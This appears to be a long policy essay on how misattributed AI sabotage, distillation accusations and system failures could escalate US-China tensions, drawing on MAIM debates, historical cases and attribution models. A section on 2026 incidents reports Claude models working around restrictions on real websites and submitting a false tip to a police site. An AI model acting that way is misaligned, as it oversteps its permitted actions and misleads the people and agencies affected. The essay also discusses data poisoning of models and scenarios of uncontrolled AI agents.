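MAIM's attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and then attacks on targets unrelated to AI, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks thinks the recursion would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

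Critics doubt that states would see enough of their rivals' AI progress for deterrence to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that chips and data centres are easier to watch than new methods. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington even though American agencies had been following Chinese AI for years. Work is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. A government might even spread false information to make its programme look weak.

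A state could also sabotage a rival because it misread what the rival was doing. In Arnold's example, the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage would then hit a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Arnold also notes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets. A laboratory that found an intruder would also have to consider whether the intruder was preparing to sabotage it.

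Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that MAIM's case for them is circular. States are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when a rival has done something that would justify sabotage.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several of these critics. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they think this is true of any race to superintelligence. Under MAIM, they argue, governments would at least discuss their limits, allow some inspection and begin with milder forms of sabotage. This is a fair reply to concerns about a rival's hidden progress, which governments would spy on and misjudge with or without MAIM. It is a weaker reply to concerns about setbacks, because a policy of sabotage gives the victim of an ordinary failure a new reason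 to suspect its rival.

The two sides also disagree about whether MAIM needs attribution. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, noted that a country under nuclear attack knows whom to blame, whereas advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM stops dangerous projects and does not depend on punishing attackers. In their view, the risk of sabotage deters a government even if no one can identify the saboteur.

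The threat of secret sabotage is probably an effective deterrent, but it also makes misattribution more likely. The threat works only if governments believe that a rival may secretly disable their AI projects. A government that believes this will also suspect the rival when a project fails on its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival will miss the warning if it takes the damage for an accident, but a saboteur who explains what happened gives up the secrecy that made the act less provocative. A state that suffers a real accident may also mistake it for a warning.

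A rival may be able to cause a setback without damaging anything. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that China could merely claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. The US might then be afraid to use the model for military work. American engineers could search for the code, but they could hardly prove it was absent.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* adds that aggressors are deterred only if they think they might get caught, and warns that AI might make confident attribution impossible. Covert sabotage would then be more tempting, and officials would have better reasons to suspect it.

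Sabotage may also achieve less than its targets fear. MIRI notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could often notice interference and return to an earlier copy. In policy exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the US and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both countries without stopping either. Even if officials in that situation knew that sabotage was common, they could still misjudge whether it had caused a particular failure.

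Delaney puts the chance that MAIM's dynamics delay AI by six months or more at about 25%. This is the product of three estimates: 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, 60% that it would then attack effectively enough to cause such a delay, and 60% that the US would back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they are little help in estimating how often states might try smaller acts of sabotage.

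*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was the earliest detailed criticism. It warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so intensely that misperception becomes very likely. Mazarr and Mueller have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their own systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience.

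Resilience would also help with misattribution. A government that can carry on after losing a data centre has time to find out what happened, while one whose entire programme depends on that data centre may feel it has to respond immediately.

### Altered answers

The September 2026 advisory on distillation gave Chinese developers a new reason to suspect American interference. One of the three immediate steps that the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended to American AI companies was to "subtly alter responses" when they suspected malicious distillation. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) called this the advisory's most striking practical recommendation, because the agencies were not asking companies to block or ban anyone.

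The recommended treatment of a customer depends on how sure a company is that the customer is distilling its model. According to Help Net Security, a company that only suspects distillation can vary its correct answers, limit the depth of its model's reasoning, or switch the customer to a weaker model. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it can alter the answers more freely. It does not need to tell the customer in either case.

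An American company that does this is changing its own service for customers it believes are breaking its rules, which is very different from breaking into a Chinese laboratory. But it does so secretly, to hinder a competitor's training, and a Chinese official could reasonably regard that as mild sabotage.

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model partly on an American model's answers, and the result is disappointing. The developer's engineers may have made a programming mistake. The American model may have been a poor teacher for theirs, which Interconnects says often happens even with unaltered answers. Or the American company may have altered the answers. The advisory made this last explanation plausible to every Chinese developer, including any that never received an altered answer.

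Blaming a rival is also convenient. An engineering team would rather tell its managers that the Americans had spoiled the data than that it had made a mistake. Z.AI, whose GLM-5.5 is already late, could blame the Americans for any weakness in the finished model.

The agencies say that Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality tests to detect such countermeasures. Good tests could clear an American company of suspicion, but they could also produce false alarms. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 answers in a collection of a million that nobody had altered.

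In August and September 2025, three separate software faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and some users suspected Anthropic of doing it on purpose. Anthropic published an explanation and said that it never reduced quality because of demand. If similar faults occurred now, a Chinese laboratory secretly collecting Claude's answers would have a much stronger reason to think Anthropic had caused them deliberately.

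It would also have trouble finding out, because a company that complained about altered answers would be admitting that it had collected them, and an American company would not want to reveal which accounts it had identified. Resellers make this harder, since a developer that bought a dataset might receive altered answers meant for someone else and not know which American company had produced them.

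Chinese officials do not seem to have objected specifically to altered answers. Reporters who asked the commerce ministry about the advisory on 9 September mentioned that it recommended defensive measures. According to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law, accused the US government of overreaching to help private companies, and said it was willing to hold talks.

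The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That wording is broad enough that Beijing could later treat altered answers as suppression.

Beijing has already blamed foreigners for AI models' output. On 9 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Japanese right-wing forces of "poisoning" data to make major international models whitewash Japan's wartime aggression. Global Times' *AI should not be used to distort historical truth* gives examples, including models that called the Nanjing Massacre the "Fall of Nanjing".

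Someone may have planted such material, but a model can also pick up a euphemism from ordinary books and web pages. To show that the poisoning was deliberate, an investigator would have to find the planted texts and connect them to the people responsible. The investigator would need the same kind of evidence if a Chinese model gave answers embarrassing to Beijing after learning from an American one.

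### Centrifuges, a Mars probe and missiles

Older technology offers examples of both kinds of mistake. Iran at first did not recognise real sabotage by Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet ran Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. The New York Times reported in 2012 that its planners had expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The Iranians shut down whole groups of machines to look for the cause and dismissed some of their own staff.

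Iran already had reason to suspect sabotage. Its nuclear chief had said that 50 centrifuges exploded in 2006 because someone had tampered with their power supplies. But the machines also often broke on their own. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges a year, or about 800. In January 2010, international inspectors noticed that it was replacing them much faster. Neither the inspectors nor, apparently, the Iranian technicians knew why.

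Security researchers outside Iran identified Stuxnet in June 2010. That November, Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged about 11% of the machines it could have reached.

The replacement rate was a useful clue, but only the program itself showed that the failures were deliberate. An AI developer with good records of its ordinary failures would have the same kind of clue. It would also need people who can find hostile code, and they might take months.

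Russia briefly made the opposite mistake. Its Phobos-Grunt probe, launched towards a moon of Mars in November 2011, never left Earth orbit. In January 2012 Vladimir Popovkin, the head of the Russian space agency, told the newspaper Izvestia that he did not want to accuse anyone, but that powerful devices could now affect spacecraft. He noted that Russian craft often failed while out of sight of Russia. Another official suggested that an American radar in the Pacific had accidentally disabled the probe.

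An inquiry then found that two parts of the onboard computer had restarted at the same time, leaving the probe waiting for instructions. Popovkin attributed this to cosmic radiation and unsuitable imported chips. Outside specialists doubted that radiation had caused the restarts in such a low orbit, and other accounts of the inquiry mentioned a programming error. Investigators can therefore rule out a foreign attack before they agree on what went wrong.

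Popovkin's observation about where Russian craft failed also had an innocent explanation. A craft in low orbit is out of any one country's sight most of the time, so most faults will occur then. Russia had also lost several other spacecraft that year, which pointed to problems in its own industry. Popovkin's hint did little harm, perhaps because he named no country and the inquiry reported within weeks.

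It is still unclear whether the United States sabotaged North Korea's missile tests in 2016. Seven of that year's eight flights of the new Musudan missile failed. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme. Some people attributed the failures to this campaign, although the newspaper acknowledged other possible explanations. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the Americans were responsible.

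Sceptics such as the missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis thought ordinary engineering problems were a better explanation. The Musudan was a new and difficult design, and North Korea's older missiles were flying much more reliably. Whether seven failures in eight flights are suspicious depends on how often one would expect the missile to fail anyway. If a missile normally fails one time in eight, at least seven failures would happen by chance in about one of every 300,000 sets of eight flights. If a troubled new design fails three times in four, the chance is 37%.

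North Korea successfully flew longer-range missiles with a different engine in 2017. This would make sense if the Musudan's engine was faulty, but also if the Americans could interfere with the Musudan but not its successors. A frontier AI model is also a new design with few predecessors, so its developer may not know what failure rate to expect.

The story was also risky for the United States. If the missiles failed because of bad engineering, American officials who let their country take credit for the failures gave North Korea a grievance over something the United States had not done.

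### Two incidents of 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

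The agencies were dealing with an American company that explained itself. If a Chinese company's model had worked around a restriction on an American government site, the agency might have traced the activity to China long before the company noticed it. Officials could then have correctly identified whose model it was but wrongly assumed that someone had told it to do this. A Chinese ministry could make the same mistake about Claude. Such mistakes would be less likely if the company monitored its models closely and reported such episodes quickly, though a rival government might not believe the report.

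*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND that tested a far more serious version of this problem. A total of 50 participants played senior US security officials responding to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing at first who was behind it. About a third of the participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

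The players favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If AI agents were acting without human control, they wanted China's urgent help in closing down networks, which was hardly compatible with the first response. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

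Players also looked for steps that would be useful no matter who was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. The exercises show why officials might want to start with such steps. They do not show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario was fictional and its designers had chosen the culprit.

Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, the Associated Press reported. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. So many failures in one week made people suspect an attack, possibly one that used AI. The government and the companies said they had found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

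Some of the outages may still have had a common cause. AI tools have been finding software flaws very quickly, and organisations are hurrying to repair them, which can cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such repairs, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. When several systems fail together, officials need to look for a shared innocent cause before they conclude that someone planned the failures.

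In November they had companies willing to describe their own faults and no military crisis to rush them. But they reached their conclusion early, and sabotage can go unnoticed for months, as it did in Iran, where technicians kept replacing broken centrifuges before anyone found Stuxnet.

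## How could a wrong attribution lead to escalation?

Officials quickly concluded that the outages of November 2026 were not attacks, and no crisis followed. Even if they had wrongly blamed a rival, the mistake would have harmed relations only if their government had acted on it. Escalation would also have required the rival to retaliate.

### From an event to a reply

Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a very strong model that it built almost entirely through its own research. American officials conclude that the laboratory copied an American model, and they bar it from renting computing power from American companies. Chinese officials, who know how the laboratory built the model, see the ban as an attempt to hold China back and respond by restricting exports of a mineral that American factories need.

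| Step | What has to hold for the conflict to grow | How it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Officials notice it and think it needs explaining | It passes for something ordinary |
| Belief | They settle on a wrong cause or culprit and are confident enough to act | Better evidence arrives first |
| Response | They have a way to hurt the rival and use it | They tolerate the event or only complain |
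| The rival's reading | The rival thinks the response was hostile | It misses the response or recognises a mistake |
| Reply | The rival does something at least as harmful | It protests, or the two sides talk |

By the last step, American officials might discover that the laboratory was innocent and still want to respond to the mineral restrictions, which China openly imposed.

Many wrong attributions never lead to escalation. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but investigators identified the intruders as teenagers in California and Israel before anyone struck the wrong target (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*,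 2020).

Governments also leave many attacks unanswered when they are fairly sure who was responsible. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, note that when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. They also found the United States surprisingly restrained after China stole the personal information of 21.5 million federal employees. If correct attributions often lead to no retaliation, many wrong ones will also lead to none.

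Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a similar chain to study how small wars might draw in great powers. They multiply the probabilities of the steps, including the probability that nobody manages to de-escalate. The same method shows why one wrong attribution is usually less dangerous than a long series of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government acts on a wrong attribution 50% of the time, and that the rival then sees the action as hostile 60% of the time. Suppose that the rival replies with something harsher in 40% of those cases, and that the two sides fail to calm things down in 30% of what remains. The chance of serious escalation is

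0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6%.

Over 20 independent mistakes of this kind, the chance that at least one would escalate is about 52%. In practice, the mistakes would probably not be independent, because the tension that makes a government quicker to act also makes its rival quicker to respond.

### How sure does a government need to be?

The rule for deciding whether to accuse a rival of theft also works for punishment, though a mistaken punishment usually costs more. If punishing a guilty rival is worth *B* to a government and punishing an innocent one costs it *C*, the government should act when it thinks the probability of guilt is above

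*C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 2 and *C* is 3, the government should act when it is more than 60% confident. These numbers are only illustrative.

Fear of falling behind lowers the threshold for punishing a rival. A chip ban slows a laboratory down whether or not it copied anything, and a government afraid of losing its lead will value the delay for its own sake. If the delay is worth 1, punishing a guilty rival is worth 3 and punishing an innocent one is worth −2, so the threshold falls to a 40% chance of guilt. If the delay is worth 2, the threshold is 20%. If it is worth 3, punishing an innocent rival is worth 0, and the government should act regardless of the evidence. The accusation would then be little more than a pretext, which is how Beijing describes American accusations.

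AI may make this fear hard to calm. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that a lead of several months might bring a massive strategic advantage, and that such a gap could prompt strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure.

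The rule also assumes that a state must either punish the rival now or let the matter drop. Waiting may be better than either if better evidence is likely to arrive within weeks and the rival can do little harm in the meantime.

### When suspects can hide behind each other

Real investigators often have several suspects. Baliga and colleagues model one defender facing several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees only a signal of what happened, such as the location of the servers behind an intrusion or the style of its code, which fits some explanations better than others. It combines this signal with its beliefs about how often each suspect attacks, then retaliates against any suspect whose probability of guilt is above a threshold. That threshold equals *C* / (*B* + *C*), in different notation.

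The defender can mistakenly think an attack happened, miss a real attack, or blame the wrong attacker. In 2018, for example, the Democratic National Committee warned the FBI of an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the hackers had been hired by the Michigan Democratic Party to simulate an attack.

One aggressive attacker can embolden the others by drawing suspicion away from them. Suppose a defender punishes a country only if it is at least 60% likely to be guilty, and a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if country X attacked as if country Y did. If X and Y attack equally often, X is about 67% likely to be guilty, so the defender punishes it. If Y begins to attack twice as often, X is only 50% likely to be guilty given the same evidence, so the defender doesn't punish it. X then has a reason to attack more often, which makes Y look less guilty in turn.

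Attackers seem to understand that investigators are inclined to blame existing suspects. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. A company outside China that wanted to distil American models might likewise buy access through Chinese resellers, because investigators already expect Chinese laboratories to be behind them.

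Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender cannot tell who carried them out. In a hypothetical example from the paper, Iran retaliates against Israel or Saudi Arabia only if it is more than 75% sure that country attacked it. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks, and the rest leave one of two kinds of trace. The first kind usually comes from Israel, so Iran is 76% sure that Israel was responsible when it sees one. The second comes only from Saudi attacks. Iran retaliates in both cases, which deters each country from some attacks.

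Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these leave the same traces that had pointed only to Saudi Arabia. If both countries went on attacking as often as before, those traces would now be only 38% likely to come from Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an apparently Israeli attack really is Israeli falls to 62%, and it stops retaliating against Israel too. In the end Iran detects more attacks than before but deters neither country, and both attack whenever they can.

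An American AI company could have a similar problem if it became much better at spotting distillation but could not tell which of a reseller's customers was responsible. It would have many more incidents to report and less confidence about each one.

Looking for near-certain evidence can also backfire. In another example, American investigators learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only some of its attacks. When they don't find it, they are more inclined to think the apparent attack is a false alarm. North Korea exploits their doubt and attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter. Watermarks in AI models' answers might have the same effect if officials came to treat a model's lack of one as proof of innocence.

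The model ends when the defender retaliates, so the punished country cannot hit back. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how misattribution weakens deterrence than how it causes escalation.

### When is it worth blaming anyone?

In the model by Edwards and colleagues, a victim decides whether to blame its attacker. Blame hurts a vulnerable attacker, perhaps because the victim can counterattack or because the publicity is damaging. If the attacker is not vulnerable, blaming it achieves nothing and makes the victim look weak.

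A victim that does not know which kind of attacker it faces should blame it when its confidence that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

*g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is the loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and *n* is the loss from doing nothing, such as public anger at an idle government. If *g* is 2, *C* is 3 and *n* is 1, the threshold is 40%. Without the public anger, it would be 60%. Public anger therefore affects a government's decision in the same way as the fear of falling behind.

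The probability in this formula differs from the probability that the suspect did it, because a government can be certain who attacked and still have good reason to say nothing. Japan did not directly accuse China when China stopped exporting rare earths, which Japanese electronics makers needed, to make Japan release a fishing boat captain. In 2016 President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Russia, but the United States blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee after public pressure had grown.

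The model also shows how an accident or an attack by an outsider can end a peaceful relationship. If the victim blames the wrong country, the accused country has to decide whether to attack in return. The peace breaks down only if the victim thinks blaming is worthwhile and the accused country thinks attacking is.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that the risk of conflict can rise when one country is much better than another at attributing attacks. The weaker country is likely to be a victim and may decide that it has little to lose by attacking first. Edwards and colleagues therefore think the situation could be more stable if both countries improved. The Iranian example suggests, though, that both would need to get better at identifying attackers as well as noticing attacks.

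### When a rival's ability is public

A government surprised by a rival's AI may also respond by racing harder. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state decides how much effort to divert from winning to safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

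Making the states' capabilities public reduces competition if it reveals a wide gap, but if the states learn that they are close, both have a reason to neglect safety, because a little extra speed could decide who wins. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning.

A state with performance *k*₁ beats a rival with performance *k*₂ with probability

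1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is decisiveness. Complete safety costs one unit of performance. In an example with bitter rivals, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. At 6, a lead equal to a tenth of the cost of complete safety gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

The danger of a close race is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. The leader's probability of avoiding disaster then equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states (measured from 0 to 1), capped at 100%. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

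Published estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI should reduce the danger of escalation if a few months' lead matters little. But if officials believe that whoever first automates AI research will win everything, news that China is only four months behind could make both countries less careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not study copying, but failing to detect a theft would probably make a race more dangerous than a false accusation would, because the rival's researchers would look closer than they are.

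In the 1950s, American officials greatly overestimated Soviet missile production. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds by 1959. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The overestimate had helped start an American buildup that continued after officials corrected their mistake, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles.

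The paper contrasts this with the space race, in which the Soviet Union openly demonstrated its ability by launching Sputnik in October 1957 and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but do not really test it, because the researchers chose them to show its different outcomes.

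### What people do in experiments and wargames

Participants in experiments on cyberattacks have often shown restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans they surveyed were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with similar effects. Schneider also studied wargames at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, in which players were reluctant to retaliate even for serious cyberattacks.

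Kreps and Schneider mainly compared methods of attack. *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023), a survey experiment by Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, tested doubt about the attacker more directly by varying how certain the attribution was and how soon it came. Both affected support for retaliation, while the scale of the damage made little difference. This is roughly what we would expect if many people have some kind of confidence threshold.

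The RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 resemble an AI crisis more closely than the cyber studies do. Players who suspected China of the deadly cyberattack in the scenario were not especially restrained. The deaths may explain why the results differ from those of the cyber studies.

Under the decision rule, it makes sense to take the steps that the players thought useful whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres. Isolating an American data centre does China no harm if China is innocent, so *C* is small and officials need very little confidence that China is to blame before doing it.

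Results from another AI game, Intelligence Rising, are less reassuring about races. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of the game held over four years. They found that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games, without a controlled comparison, and people playing a game about an AI race may be readier to race than real officials.

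Survey respondents usually make one decision and never face a rival's reply. The surveys are therefore better evidence about a government's first response than about what happens after the rival retaliates. Restraint at the start would still prevent many escalations, because the rival would have nothing to respond to.

### Economic, covert and military escalation

A government needs much more confidence for some responses than for others, mainly because some mistakes cost more. The figures below are again illustrative.

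| Response | Value if the rival is guilty (*B*) | Cost if it is innocent (*C*) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict trade with a laboratory | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Secretly sabotage its data centre | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Bomb its data centre | 2 | 38 | 95% |

Trade restrictions are the most likely response to a wrong attribution because they require the least confidence in the attribution. Officials can also reverse them fairly easily once they discover the mistake. But the restrictions are usually public, so the target knows who imposed them and its government may feel it has to respond.

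Covert action is less predictable because the target has to make an attribution of its own. It may never notice the sabotage, or may mistake it for an accident. Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution might even contain a conflict. If one country secretly retaliates against the wrong country, the innocent country may not know whom to hit back at, and the conflict stops there. But it could also blame a third country and spread the conflict.

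Secrecy can also make both sides overconfident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

A military strike requires near certainty, and governments have usually had ways to avoid one. Kempkey and colleagues report that no Cold War proxy conflict turned into a war between the great powers, but attribute this to crisis management that sometimes barely worked. The powers could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Their clients also had some independence, so a patron did not have to answer for everything a client did.

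AI may weaken some of these protections, for example by leaving officials less time to find out what happened. In the dispute over copying, a company's independence from Beijing offers a protection similar to a client's independence from its patron. If Washington accuses only the company, Beijing can discipline it or quietly tell it to stop. But a Chinese official who disciplines the company after Washington has said that Beijing ordered the copying appears to be admitting it.

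Requiring high confidence before military action does not fully protect against a conflict that begins with trade. A government that is 35% sure of copying might restrict a laboratory's access to chips, and the rival might reply by cutting off minerals. Because officials would be certain who had cut off the minerals, the two countries could reach a severe confrontation without anyone ever having been 95% sure about the copying.

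### Measures that could limit the harm

When a government publishes its evidence, outsiders have a chance to find mistakes before it acts. Anyone with a list of model releases could find the impossible dates in the September 2026 advisory, for example. Publication also makes a true accusation more convincing. According to Edwards and colleagues, many experts doubted that North Korea had hacked Sony until the FBI released more evidence. But publishing evidence also shows the rival which traces to hide. Release dates and the physical structure of a chip are safe to publish because the rival already knows them or cannot change them. How a company links accounts to each other is much more sensitive.

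Stating confidence is easier and reveals less. An official could say that copying is very likely, that it probably explains a small part of the gain, and that there is little evidence about what the rival's government knew. Other officials would then be less likely to justify sabotage with a finding that is only strong enough to support a trade restriction. But the rival might learn how much doubt it has to create to avoid punishment, particularly if the government also announced how confident it must be before it punishes a rival.

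*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a short essay by the three researchers behind the model with several attackers, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. The researchers give a reason for restraint in their 2020 paper. As deterrence improves and real attacks become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the attacks a government thinks it sees, so retaliating on weak evidence becomes more dangerous.

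Incident alerts, in which a company or government promptly reports a fault or an AI system's unintended behaviour, have the strongest support from the models. Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, whereas improving detection may not. An alert would also stop some chains of escalation at the first step, before officials began looking for a culprit. But it may expose a weakness that the rival can exploit, or show how far a project has got. If the race is close and winning would be decisive, that information could lead the rival to take fewer safety precautions. An alert that gives the time, the systems affected and the likely cause, but not the model's abilities, would avoid most of these risks.

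Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The call includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call may help its signatories avoid blaming one another, but it does not give Washington and Beijing a way to warn each other.

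Direct channels between governments would let an accused country respond before its accuser acts. A simple denial is weak evidence of innocence. Baliga and colleagues point out that suspects will send only messages that make retaliation against them less likely, so guilty and innocent countries will both deny everything. A channel is more useful for sharing information that the other side can check, such as the time of a fault or the customer behind an account. But asking about a particular account reveals that investigators have found it. A government might accept revealing this before a serious response but not before a routine one.

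Governments could also use such channels to agree on limits before a crisis. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends confidence-building measures on how states deploy AI, and clear norms on the legality of attacking AI infrastructure in war. If a government knew that its rival regarded a strike on a data centre as an act of war, it would be less likely to order one thinking it was a limited response. But stating such a red line tells the rival which facilities matter most, and may lead it to think it can safely attack the others.

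Britain plans to seek agreement on its proposed Manchester Compact at the G20 during its 2027 presidency. The compact could include both of the main rivals, the United States and China, because they are G20 members. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Of these, disclosure would do the most to prevent mistaken blame, but only if alerts reached the other government within hours or days, because a yearly report would arrive long after officials had decided whom to blame.

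## Did the accusations of 2025 and 2026 raise tensions between the United States and China?

In 2026, American officials repeatedly accused Chinese companies of copying AI models, and Chinese officials repeatedly denied it. The two governments' actions are a better guide to tension than their statements. In the second half of the year, the United States sanctioned several Chinese companies and restricted Chinese use of American chips abroad, while China proposed new controls on its own technology. Over the same months, the two presidents met twice and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

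### Threats against Moonshot and DeepSeek

The distillation accusation came closest to bringing a penalty in July. On 21 July, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would consider sanctions and the Entity List when foreign companies' actions amounted to theft of intellectual property, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported (Hamit, 2026). Michael Kratsios named Moonshot the next day. As of early December, the Commerce Department does not appear to have added Moonshot to the Entity List.

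The United States had already left DeepSeek off its trade blacklist twice. In March 2025, two months after R1 alarmed Washington, the Commerce Department listed 80 organisations, including AI and supercomputing groups that it accused of helping China's military. DeepSeek was not among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Later that year, a committee of several agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off on listing any of them to avoid angering Beijing, according to Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*. By June 2026, the department had listed nobody since the previous October, its longest pause in more than a decade.

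The committee made its decision before Anthropic published its evidence against DeepSeek in February 2026. A State Department official had already accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to get American chips through shell companies. Officials therefore had reasons to list DeepSeek apart from the distillation charge, and Anthropic's evidence did not persuade them to end the delay.

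Beijing made its own threat in September, promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese AI companies over distillation.

### Draft controls and sanctions in October

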